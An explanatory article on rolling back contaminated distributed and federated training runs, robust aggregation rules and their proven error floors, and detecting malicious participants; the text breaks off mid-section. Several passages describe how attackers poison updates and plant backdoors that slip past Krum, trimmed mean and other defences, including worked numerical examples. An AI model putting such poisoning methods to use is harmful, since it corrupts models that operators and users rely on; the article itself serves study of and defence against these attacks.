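# Rolling a distributed training run back to a clean checkpoint, and what can be certified about the recovered model

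## Distributed training, contamination, and four meanings of "recovered"

Distributed training trains one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine works through its own share of the data and contributes small corrections to a shared model, which improves over hundreds or thousands of rounds. Each contributing machine or organisation is a participant, called a worker in a data centre and a client in federated learning, where participants keep their data private and send only their corrections to a central server. A participant's chip may miscalculate without reporting an error, or an intruder may take over a few participating phones and send corrections designed to spoil the model. Each round starts from the previous round's result, so the damage enters the state of the model and affects every later step. Any such effect is called contamination.

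Operators save checkpoints in case something goes wrong during training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model and usually of the optimiser state (the quantities that the training algorithm carries from step to step). Once operators learn that some participants sent corrupted contributions, they can roll back, which means excluding those participants, discarding the current model and resuming from an earlier checkpoint. They can instead retrain from scratch, which takes more computation because they repeat the whole run from a fresh initial model without the excluded participants. Researchers usually compare other recoveries with retraining from scratch. In either case, the operator would like to call the resulting model recovered, but people use that word for at least four different claims.

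### One round of training

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, a study of how to repair federated models after an attack, split a round into three steps. The server sends the current model, a long list of parameters w(t), to the participants. Participant i works out how the model's error on its own data would change with each parameter, and returns the result, a gradient gᵢ, as its update. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule A and takes one step:

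w(t+1) = w(t) − η · A(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here n is the number of participants and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Federated systems often vary this scheme. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) attacks a version in which the server picks a random subset of clients each round, and each client trains for a while on its own data before returning the total change in its parameters. "Update" refers to what a participant sends in either scheme.

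The simplest aggregation rule is an average. FedAvg, Google's original rule for federated learning, weights each client by the size of its dataset. The median and the trimmed mean treat every parameter separately. For each parameter, the median takes the middle value of the n updates, and the trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. Both are robust aggregation rules, meaning their error stays bounded when a limited share of the updates is arbitrary.

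A plain average puts no bound on one participant's influence. Suppose 99 participants each send +1 for some parameter and the hundredth wants the average to be −1. It sends −199, and the average is (99 − 199)/100 = −1. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves the general case, in which one of n participants can make the average equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other updates. The same method works on any fixed weighted sum that gives the participant nonzero weight. An attacker who cannot see the other updates has less precise control but can still swamp the honest updates with a large enough one.

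### Who can check the work

In a data centre, one operator owns the machines and holds the data, so it can rerun any step and compare the results. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of large models, describes a training system that immediately repeats a step when its metrics look suspicious, then compares checksums from each device to find the faulty chip. The system replayed about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those replays revealed real hardware corruption, which is roughly 15 in every 100,000 steps. On earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to roll back and repeat many possibly corrupt steps.

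A federated server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot recompute an update to check whether the client computed it honestly. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker, because the server cannot detect an abnormal update or trace it to its sender.

In the older training system for Google's keyboard app, Gboard, phones computed gradients, which were hidden behind secure aggregation. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Gboard now uses, in which phones upload encrypted training data and all the training happens on servers inside trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a processor that run only pre-announced code and that the operator cannot look into. The design also restricts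 rollback. In the paper's example, a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206 may resume from the end of round 200 at the earliest. Repeating older rounds would release a second noisy version of the same results and so reveal more about the users than the privacy budget allows.

Open training runs over the internet fall in between. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model with unvetted participants, on text that the organisers had divided into known shards. Because the data are known, a validator can test a sample of the updates directly by measuring how much each one lowers the model's error on small batches. It penalises participants whose updates help more on random data than on their assigned shard. The system also scales updates relative to their median size. Under such a rule, the −199 above would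 shrink to about −1 and the average would be 0.98. This limits only the size of each update, so a group of attackers can still push together in a bad direction. *Agora* (2026) reports another open run, in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days.

### What goes wrong

Theorists attribute every kind of misbehaviour to "Byzantine" participants, which may send anything, through malice or malfunction. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) count software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and malicious players among the causes, and assume that the server does not know in advance which participants are Byzantine. They explain that Byzantine participants are hard to identify because honest participants hold different data and therefore send different updates (heterogeneity). An honest hospital with unusual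 patients may look much like an attacker, and an attacker can hide among the varied honest updates.

An untargeted attack tries to make the model err often on ordinary inputs, and an operator who watches test accuracy has a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger and leaves ordinary accuracy intact. The trigger may be a patch of white pixels or something in the scene itself, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' example of a classifier that labels every purple car a bird. They found that one attacker, selected in a single round, could bring the joint model to 100 per cent accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker needed to compromise only 8 of them to reach 50 per cent backdoor accuracy, compared with 400 for an attacker who could only poison training data.

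Silent data corruption is an accidental hardware fault that returns a wrong number without reporting an error. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had pulled from service, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. At any single step, the faults disturbed the gradient by at most 5.1 per cent of its size. Over a pretraining run, the error curves stayed nearly identical while the parameters drifted steadily apart. One machine showed no divergence until step 450, so a clean record early in a run does not guarantee that the later part is clean. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines did about as well as the healthy ones, but one had a spike in its error near the end of training and finished with zero accuracy on its task. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability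 Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that, for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, recomputing the latest step was an effective remedy when the fault was caught immediately.

Malicious clients are rarely so easy to catch in time, because a detector needs many updates before it can decide with confidence. A hypothetical federated run has 100 clients, 2,000 planned rounds and a checkpoint after every 100 rounds. Twenty of the clients are malicious and send their first bad updates in round 801. An alarm goes off after round 1,400. The size of the run matches the default test of Cao and colleagues on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but the attackers in that test are active in every round. The checkpoints and the timing of the attack and alarm are invented.

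The operator knows only that an alarm went off, so it has to work out who the 20 attackers are and when they started. If it knew both, it would roll back to the checkpoint from round 800, the last clean one, since the six saved after it are all contaminated. That would discard 600 rounds and leave 1,200 to run, compared with 2,000 for retraining from scratch. Cao and colleagues warn that a server that does not know the round of the attack may be unable simply to roll back. If the operator finds only 18 of the 20 attackers, the other two take part in the retraining.

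### Four claims

Suppose the operator has finished the job and announces that the model has recovered. It may mean any of the following.

(1) The model is near a good solution for the honest participants' data. Allouah and colleagues make this precise. Let L_H be the average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) over the set H of honest participants. A training method is (f, ε)-Byzantine resilient if, despite f Byzantine participants, it outputs a model θ with

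‖∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the squared size of the gradient, so the condition describes a point where the honest loss is nearly flat and a small step would reduce it little. The loss there may still be much higher than the minimum. The definition requires only flatness because finding the true minimum is computationally intractable in general for models such as neural networks. In the illustration, L_H is the average loss over the 80 honest clients, and the server can neither see their data nor be sure which clients they are.

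(2) The recovered model's parameters ŵ are close to the parameters w of a model retrained from scratch. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance ‖ŵ − w‖ for their method. Their assumptions include that the loss has a single bowl-like shape and that the server has detected every malicious client. They add that these assumptions may not hold for neural networks.

(3) The recovery meets the definition of certified unlearning, which comes from research on deleting people's data from trained models. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, state it as follows. Let D be the training data, Z the part to remove, and D∖Z the rest. Let A be the learning procedure and U the unlearning procedure, both of which involve some randomness. Write X for the model that U produces from the already trained model A(D), and Y for the model A(D∖Z) that comes from training without Z. Then U is an (ε,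 δ) certified unlearning procedure for A if, for every possible choice of Z and every set S of possible models,

P[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[Y ∈ S] + δ

P[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[X ∈ S] + δ

The unlearned model is about as likely to have any given property as the retrained model would be. The factor e^ε limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance added to that limit. This ε is unrelated to the one in Byzantine resilience. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, if retraining would produce a certain defect 1 per cent of the time, unlearning may produce it at most about 2.7 per cent of the time.

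An auditor cannot certify a recovered model from its parameters alone and has to examine how the trainer obtained it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different batches of data can produce practically the same gradient, so a trainer can often reach the same parameters with or without a given data point. Closeness in parameters therefore does not prove that the data point was removed.

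(4) The model lacks a named bad behaviour. For a backdoor, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. In one MNIST test by Cao and colleagues, with 40 malicious clients and trimmed-mean aggregation, both their recovery method and retraining from scratch reduced this rate from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Measuring the rate requires the trigger, which the experimenters had because they planted it. An operator after a real attack usually doesn't have the trigger and must instead use tests that search for unknown backdoors.

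### Why one claim does not give another

A two-parameter model is enough to show that claims (1), (2) and (4) differ. It predicts a·x + b·z, where x is an ordinary measurement and z is a reading that is zero in all honest data. Every honest example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 1, so the honest loss is ½(a − 1)² and does not depend on b. Training on honest data from a = b = 0 leads to a = 1, b = 0. The attacker can set z to 1,000, and the named bad behaviour occurs if this moves the prediction by 5 or more.

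| Recovered model (a, b) | (1) Good for honest data | (2) Close to the retrained model | (4) Free of the bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | yes | no, 10 away | no, prediction moves by 10,000 |
| (1, 0.01) | yes | yes, 0.01 away | no, prediction moves by 10 |
| (−50, 0) | no | no, 51 away | yes |
| (0, 0), one attacker missed | no | yes, identical | yes |

To explain the last row, suppose the operator retrains with a plain average over 80 honest clients and one undetected attacker, who sends updates as if its correct answer were −80. The honest and malicious updates cancel at a = 0, so the model retrained from scratch predicts zero for everything. A recovery method that reproduces this model exactly fully satisfies the closeness criterion, but the result is useless to the honest clients.

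Larger models behave in the same way. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, faulty machines produced different parameters from healthy ones but nearly the same training error, and the models that Bagdasaryan and colleagues backdoored kept their accuracy on the main task. Closeness to clean parameters does not rule out a backdoor. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest change to clean text classifiers that would plant one. In a network that sorts subjective from objective sentences, a change of 0.47 per cent in the overall size of the parameters made the backdoor work every time, while ordinary accuracy rose from 88.0 to 88.5 per cent. A second type of network needed changes of 2 per cent or more for comparable success. A bound on distance would have to be very tight to exclude such a backdoor, and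 nobody knows in general how tight.

Certified unlearning has a different weakness. Mu and Klabjan note that a procedure that ignores the data and always outputs random parameters satisfies the definition perfectly. More important for recovery, the definition compares the result with training on whatever the operator decided to keep. That is a good standard if every remaining participant is honest. But if some attackers remain, and retraining with them would produce a backdoored model 99 per cent of the time, a procedure certified with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 must also produce one at least 97 per cent of the time.

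In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated part of the training data of image classifiers, then retrained from scratch without the manipulated examples that a developer was assumed to have found. When 1 per cent of the data was manipulated, finding 80 per cent of the bad examples was not enough to remove the harm. They conclude that retraining from scratch is no longer a gold standard when some manipulated data go unnoticed, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the point. One shortcut method removed a backdoor when only 10 per cent of the poisoned examples had been identified, but it reduced ordinary accuracy considerably and failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes. These experiments used central datasets, where a developer can inspect the remaining examples, whereas a federated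 server has to rely on what its remaining clients report.

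## How far robust aggregation limits the damage

A server that cannot check its clients' reports can still use its aggregation rule to limit how far any one report moves the model. The rule applies from the first round, well before anyone detects an attack, so the choice of rule affects how badly the model has been damaged by the time of a rollback. It also affects how much damage occurs during retraining if the operator has missed an attacker.

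### Four rules on seven numbers

Suppose seven participants send updates for a model with a single parameter. Five are honest and send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the server should ideally use their average, 3. The other two are Byzantine and both send 100. The plain average of all seven updates is 30.7.

The median is 4. The trimmed mean, set to tolerate two attackers, averages 3, 4 and 5, which also gives 4.

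Krum keeps one participant's entire update and discards the rest. In the version that Allouah and colleagues analyse in *Fixing by Mixing*, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f nearest updates, counting itself, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers the server wants to tolerate. Krum returns the update with the lowest score. In this example, n − f is five. The update 3 scores 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, the updates 2 and 4 score 15 each, and the others score more, so Krum returns 3.

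*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposed centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, by default the previous round's aggregate, and subtracts it from each update. It shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to exactly τ, averages the differences, and adds the average to v. For updates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100 and 100, with v = 2 and τ = 2, the differences are −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 98 and 98. Clipping turns the last three into 2, so the average is 8/7 and the aggregate is about 3.14. Repeating the process from each new aggregate would move the result towards 4, though Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass is often enough in practice.

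Now let the two attackers send 5 instead of 100.

| Rule | Attackers send 100 | Attackers send 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 30.7 | 3.57 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | 4 |
| Krum | 3 | 4 |
| Centred clipping (v = 2, τ = 2) | 3.14 | 3.14 |

An honest participant also sent 5, so the attackers can't be identified from the numbers alone. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum now all end further from 3 than the plain average does. Robust rules remove the catastrophic errors, but they can make moderate errors that averaging would have reduced.

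Some robust aggregation rules lose accuracy even when every participant is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 honest participants on data in which half the examples showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on, halving each time. Each update was computed from a single example, so most updates came from the two most common digits. The median, Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) learned only those two digits, which limited accuracy to 75 per cent. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit.

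### The (f, κ) guarantee

Comparing rules on examples does not settle how they behave in the worst case. *Fixing by Mixing* therefore defines a single number for each rule. An aggregation rule A is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and every set S containing n − f of them,

‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the updates in S. The server does not know which n − f participants are honest, so the condition has to hold for every group of that size. For the honest group, the left-hand side is the squared distance between the aggregate and the honest average, and the right-hand side is κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the example above the honest variance is 2 and the trimmed mean has a squared error of 1. If all honest participants sent the same update, the variance would be zero and the attackers could do nothing.

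No rule can bring κ down to zero. Suppose 100 participants send updates, 80 of them 0 and 20 of them 1, and the rule must tolerate 20 attackers. If the 80 who sent 0 are the honest ones, their updates have no variance, so the rule has to return 0. But the honest participants might instead be the 20 who sent 1 and 60 of those who sent 0. Their average is 0.25 and their variance 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. Allouah and colleagues use this argument to prove that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule.

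They also prove values of κ for the familiar rules. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) adds a rule closely related to centred clipping, with κ = 2f/(n − 3f). The formulas give these values for 100 participants.

| Rule | Proved κ, 1 attacker | Proved κ, 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues | 0.02 | 1 |
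| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 2.67 |
| Median | 4.08 | 7.11 |
| Krum | 6.06 | 8 |

The values for the median and Krum remain large even with only one attacker, and this is not just a weakness of the proofs. If 50 honest participants send −1, another 50 send +1, and one attacker also sends +1, the honest average is 0, but the attacker moves the median to +1. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns about 0.01.

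*Fixing by Mixing* describes nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before applying the rule. If the rule alone has coefficient κ, the rule with mixing has a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). For the median with one attacker among 100, mixing lowers the proved bound from 4.08 to 0.41. With 20 attackers the bound with mixing is higher than without it, at 16.2, so the formula gives no reason to use mixing at that share.

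Allouah and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 17 participants, 4 of them Byzantine, on very uneven data. Under the most damaging of five attacks, mixing raised the best accuracy reached from 19 to 75 per cent for the median and from 27 to 79 per cent for the trimmed mean. The proved constants are evidently pessimistic. The same system reached 98 per cent without attackers, so the attack still did considerable damage.

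### From one round to a whole run

The guarantee for a single round depends on how much honest updates differ, so a guarantee for a whole run needs an assumption about those differences. Earlier theory usually assumed that the variance of the honest gradients was at most a constant G². *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails even for fitting a line by least squares. In its example, one participant's gradient is θ and the other's is 0, so the variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does.

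They use a looser condition, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. Write gᵢ for the gradient of honest participant i and g for the honest average, ∇L_H(θ). Then for every model θ,

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

G measures the disagreement that remains when the gradient of the honest loss is zero, and B measures how fast disagreement grows with the size of that gradient. In the least-squares example, the average gradient is θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

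The convergence result follows in a few steps. Let R be the aggregate that the server uses in place of g. Putting the honest gradients into the definition of (f, κ)-robustness gives

‖R − g‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖g‖²

Gaucher and colleagues point out that this already reduces the problem to a familiar one, gradient descent with an inexact gradient, whose error has a fixed part and a part proportional to the true gradient. Suppose that the honest gradient changes at a limited rate M as the model moves, and that the server uses a learning rate of 1/M. A standard inequality then shows that one step lowers the honest loss by at least

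(1/2M) · (‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖²) ≥ (1/2M) · ((1 − κB²)‖g‖² − κG²)

Progress is certain only while the right-hand side is positive, that is, while ‖g‖² is larger than κG²/(1 − κB²). The total fall over T rounds cannot exceed D, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up the steps gives the theorem in *Robust Distributed Learning*, which holds whenever κB² < 1:

average of ‖g‖² over T rounds ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2MD/((1 − κB²)T)

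The last term shrinks as training goes on. It is the only term that depends on the starting model, which matters for retraining. The other term, called the error floor, does not depend on T. The factor 1 − κB² also appears with T in the denominator of the last term, so attackers may slow training as well as worsen its result. It is still unknown whether this slowdown is unavoidable for every method.

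An operator cannot tell from an average over rounds which round's model to keep. For the case B = 0, *Fixing by Mixing* has the server keep the model with the smallest aggregate R, which the server can measure, and proves a floor of 4κG² for that model.

A longer run does not remove the floor, as the example with seven participants shows. Suppose each of the five honest participants has the loss ½(θ − c)², which is lowest when the parameter θ equals its own number c, with c = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Their average loss is lowest at θ = 3. The two attackers compute their updates as if their number were 5. The trimmed mean of the seven gradients is then θ − 4 in every round, so training settles at θ = 4, where the average honest gradient is 1. More rounds do not change this, and a smaller learning rate only makes training reach 4 more slowly. The attackers exploit the disagreement among honest participants,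 which is as large at the honest optimum as anywhere else.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses the same mechanism to prove that the floor exists. The paper constructs an aggregation rule that, in every round, makes the largest error its κ allows, and shows that these errors add up to a steady drift towards the optimum of a distorted loss.

### The limit for every method

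No rule that uses only the updates can avoid this, because they don't show the server which participants are attackers. Take the updates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 again. If two of the participants who sent 5 are attackers, the honest average is 3. If the attackers are the two who sent 1 and 2, it is 4.4. The server receives the same seven numbers either way, so whatever it returns will be wrong by at least 0.7 in one of the two cases.

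*Robust Distributed Learning* turns this into a theorem about all distributed algorithms. Its proof divides the participants into three groups. The first f participants have a loss with its minimum at a distant point z, another f have an equally steep loss with its minimum at 0, and the remaining n − 2f have a much flatter loss, also with its minimum at 0. Either of the two steep groups could be the attackers, so any model the algorithm outputs is a poor one for the honest participants in at least one of these cases, by an amount that grows with the squared distance to z. G limits how far away z can be, and B limits how much steeper the first two groups' losses can be than the third's.

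The result has two parts. No algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless the share of attackers satisfies

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below that breakdown share, no algorithm can guarantee a squared honest gradient smaller than

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

For losses shaped like a single bowl, the excess honest loss has a similar limit, with 1/(8μ) in place of ¼, where μ is the smallest curvature of the honest loss. Apart from the constant, this limit equals the floor κG²/(1 − κB²) for a rule with the best possible κ, f/(n − 2f), so there is little room for improvement in theory.

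The hypothetical run from the previous section had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table compares the limit, without its factor of ¼, with the floors that the theorem gives for two actual rules.

| B² | Limit for any method | Proved floor, clipping rule (κ = 1) | Proved floor, trimmed mean (κ = 2.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 G² | G² | 2.67 G² |
| 0.25 | 0.36 G² | 1.33 G² | 8 G² |
| 1 | 0.5 G² | none | none |
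| 2 | G² | none | none |
| 3 | no finite guarantee | none | none |

"None" means that κB² has reached 1 and the theorem no longer applies, though the rule may still work on a particular dataset. For the trimmed mean, this happens at B² = 0.375, far below the value of 3 at which every method loses its guarantee. The theoretical limit of one third for B = 0 therefore describes an ideal rule, and the proved floor for the trimmed mean is eight times as high.

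B² is hard to determine for a real run. For convex losses, *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that the condition always holds with B² = 2r − 1, where r is the ratio of the sharpest curvature in any honest participant's loss to the weakest curvature of their average loss. A modest r of 10 gives B² = 19 and a breakdown share of 1 in 21. The true B² may be much smaller, but nobody can guarantee that in advance.

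The breakdown share seems to matter in practice. Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest participants images of a single digit and added between one and nine attackers. Training with mixing and any of four robust rules failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the total, which is the breakdown share for B² = 2. The older theory placed the breakdown at one half. In a separate least-squares experiment, the proved upper bound followed the shape of the measured error. But when more than a quarter of participants were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss of the untrained model and so guaranteed nothing useful.

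### Small biases, repeated

Attackers can get close to these limits without sending anything that looks unusual. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which corrupted participants shift many parameters slightly in a harmful direction while staying within the spread of honest updates. The attackers could estimate this spread from the data on the machines they controlled, without seeing anyone else's updates. Defences that judged each round on its own let the changes through. With a fifth of the participants corrupted, the accuracy of a classifier for small colour images fell by about half under some defences. Plain averaging withstood this attack better than the trimmed mean or Krum, as it did in the table of seven numbers, although cruder attacks would defeat plain averaging.

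Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the same weakness affects every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the participants' names separately in each round. This includes any rule that uses only the current round's updates, such as the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. Let δ be the share of attackers and σ² the variance of honest updates from random data sampling. For any such method, there is a simple bowl-shaped problem on which the expected excess loss remains at least on the order of δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. The honest participants in this theorem all draw on the same data distribution, so the error comes from sampling noise alone and would exist even with G = 0.

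Memory helps because averaging over many rounds reduces the noise in updates but does not remove a deliberate bias. Suppose honest updates for some parameter vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker shifts its own updates by 0.5. In any single round, the shift can't be distinguished from the noise. Over 100 rounds, an honest participant's average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker's offset is five times that.

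Worker momentum applies this idea without requiring the server to keep records. Each honest participant i sends a running average of its gradients,

mᵢ(t) = β · mᵢ(t−1) + (1 − β) · gᵢ(t)

where β close to 1 means a long memory. With β = 0.99 the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds. Honest messages then lie much closer together, and since a robust rule's error depends on their spread, attackers have less room to hide. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with identically distributed data and a suitable rule, the average squared gradient falls towards zero at a rate of order

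√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ))

For 100 participants, 1/n + δ is 0.01 without attackers and 0.21 with 20 of them. Ignoring constants, the run with attackers needs 21 times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. But the constants can be enormous. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10 per cent attackers and has a factor of 4,000 in the error. The experimental results are more encouraging. With 25 participants, 5 of them using the attack of Baruch and colleagues, centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without an attack.

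The proof also requires that the same participants are Byzantine throughout. If attackers could take over a different group in each round, the negative result would apply to every method, with or without memory. The hypothetical run meets this requirement even though its attackers behave well until round 801, because a Byzantine participant may send honest updates for any number of rounds. In practice, momentum also needs participants who return, because a phone that joins a federated run once or twice has almost no updates to average.

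### What the 2026 analyses change

Momentum removes the error due to sampling noise, but no amount of averaging removes the differences caused by honest participants holding different data. Ruan and colleagues separate the two effects under the full (G, B) condition, proving an error floor of order κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum and κG²/(1 − κB²) with it. They also prove matching lower bounds for each part. These improve on the 2023 limit when a rule's κ is well above f/(n − 2f), because they show that the κ in the floor is not an artefact of the proof. The rule that attains the floor was built for that purpose, so the trimmed mean or Krum may still do better than their own κ suggests.

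Ruan and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They first trained digit classifiers using robust rules with 17 participants and no attackers. Momentum brought the results close to those of plain averaging when the data were similar across participants and each update came from a single example. It made almost no difference when the data were very uneven and the updates came from batches of 64, and a clear gap from plain averaging remained. With four attackers, uneven data and noisy updates, momentum reduced the error under all three attacks tried but never closed the gap.

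Gaucher and colleagues study accelerated methods, which reach the error floor in fewer rounds but do not lower it. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss, while accelerated methods need only about its square root. Earlier analyses that allowed for an error proportional to the gradient required κB² to be smaller than one over the condition number, and the new one requires only that it be smaller than one over the square root of the condition number. With a condition number of 10,000, this raises the limit on κB² from about 0.0001 to 0.01, ignoring constants. The condition is still demanding, because with 20 per cent attackers κ is at least a third, so B² could be no more than 0.03.

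Large language models are increasingly trained with other optimisers, which the older theorems do not cover. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) analyses one of these, Muon, which adjusts each momentum matrix so that the step has about the same strength in all its main directions. The server robustly aggregates the participants' momenta and then makes this adjustment. The error bound again contains a floor due to heterogeneity, which a smaller step or more momentum does not remove. Because the analysis measures errors by average distance instead of average squared distance, the factor multiplying the spread among honest participants cannot in general fall below one half, even when there are few attackers. In simulated attacks on image classifiers and a language model with 38 million parameters, the Muon version outperformed ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

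All of these results concern a single model shared by everyone. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), participants share only the part of the network that turns inputs into features, and each trains and keeps its own final layer. The server aggregates only updates to the shared part. If the same features can fit every honest participant's data once each has its own final layer, honest updates to the shared part converge toward one another as training proceeds. The persistent heterogeneity term then disappears from the bound, and the remaining errors shrink with more rounds or more data per participant.

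This is the only one of the four analyses that removes the floor, but it needs stronger assumptions. Each participant must fit its final layer exactly, κ must be small enough, and the features must satisfy several regularity conditions near the true solution. If no common set of features suits all honest participants, the original problem returns. An operator who needs one model for all users cannot use the method.

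### What the guarantees leave open

Every guarantee in this section depends on a cap on the number of attackers, which the server must choose but cannot check. Suppose the participant who sent 5 in the first example is a third attacker, and all three attackers send 100. A trimmed mean set for two attackers drops two values from each end and averages the remaining 3, 4 and 100 to get 35.7, while the honest average is 2.5. A higher cap reduces accuracy even if nobody attacks. Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that a rule built to tolerate f attackers can have a squared error of at least f/(n − f) times the variance when all n participants are honest. For a rule that tolerates 20 attackers among 100 participants, that is a quarter of the variance.

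The cap must also be below half, so honest participants must be the majority. One person who registers many false clients can break this condition, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification. The server must also be honest, since it computes the aggregate and could replace it with anything. G and B are even harder to verify, because they describe only the honest participants, and the server would need to know who those are. If the operator later excludes some participants, n, f, G and B all change, and the bounds need recomputing for those who remain.

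Even when every assumption holds, the bounds apply only to the honest loss, which is claim (1) from the previous section. They limit the size of the aggregate's error but not its direction, so an attacker can use the permitted error to plant a backdoor.

The two-parameter model a·x + b·z shows how this can happen under Krum. As before, z is zero in all honest data, and the attacker can later set it to 1,000. Half of the 80 honest clients have a correct answer of 0 and half have an answer of 2, so a = 1 is the best compromise. At a = 1, the honest updates are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the numbers are the gradients for a and b. All 20 attackers send (0, −0.9). Their updates lie between the two honest groups and score 108.6, while the honest updates score 116.2. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it selects an attacker's. With a learning rate of 0.1, b grows by 0.09 per round,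 and the honest updates never reduce it because their gradients for b are zero. After 100 rounds b is 9, and the trigger z = 1,000 moves the prediction by 9,000. Because a stays at 1, the average honest gradient is exactly zero in every round, so the model satisfies even the strictest version of claim (1).

The trimmed mean would stop this attack. It treats b separately, all 80 honest updates for b are zero, and the attackers' values fall among those it drops. In real networks, attackers' values rarely stand out so clearly, because honest updates vary in nearly every parameter. Baruch and colleagues kept their changes within that variation and planted backdoors in digit classifiers despite the trimmed mean and Krum, while ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The backdoors also worked in the classifier for colour images, but accuracy fell further. Karimireddy and colleagues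 treat backdoors as a separate problem from the one their theorems address, and describe it as an open challenge.

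## Finding the culprits and dating the contamination

To roll back, an operator needs to know which participants sent corrupted updates and in which round the first one arrived. Robust aggregation limits the damage in each round but does not identify who caused it or when it began. The usual remedy is to keep a record for each participant and wait until one looks wrong. This does not work with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates.

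### Adding up each participant's updates

Worker momentum exposes small biases by averaging over many rounds, and a server can do something similar by summing each participant's updates. Suppose all honest participants draw on the same data and, for one parameter, their updates vary around the true gradient with a standard deviation of 1. After t rounds, an honest participant's total typically differs from the expected total by about √t. An attacker who adds 0.25 to every update shifts their total by 0.25t. If the server flags anyone whose total is off by more than 4√t, a margin that few honest participants ever exceed by chance, it typically flags the attacker after 256 rounds.

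Attackers who wait before attacking are harder to catch. In the hypothetical run, the 20 attackers' totals already contain 800 rounds of ordinary noise when the attack starts. With the same bias of 0.25, a typical attacker then needs about 600 more rounds to cross the line, and so crosses it close to round 1,400, when the alarm went off.

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li built an algorithm with a proof on this idea in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). Their server keeps two running totals for participant i, summed over all rounds s so far:

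Bᵢ = Σ gᵢ(s)

Aᵢ = Σ ⟨gᵢ(s), w(s) − w(1)⟩

B is the sum of the updates. A is the sum of each update's inner product with the model's displacement from its starting point w(1), which measures how far the update points along that displacement.

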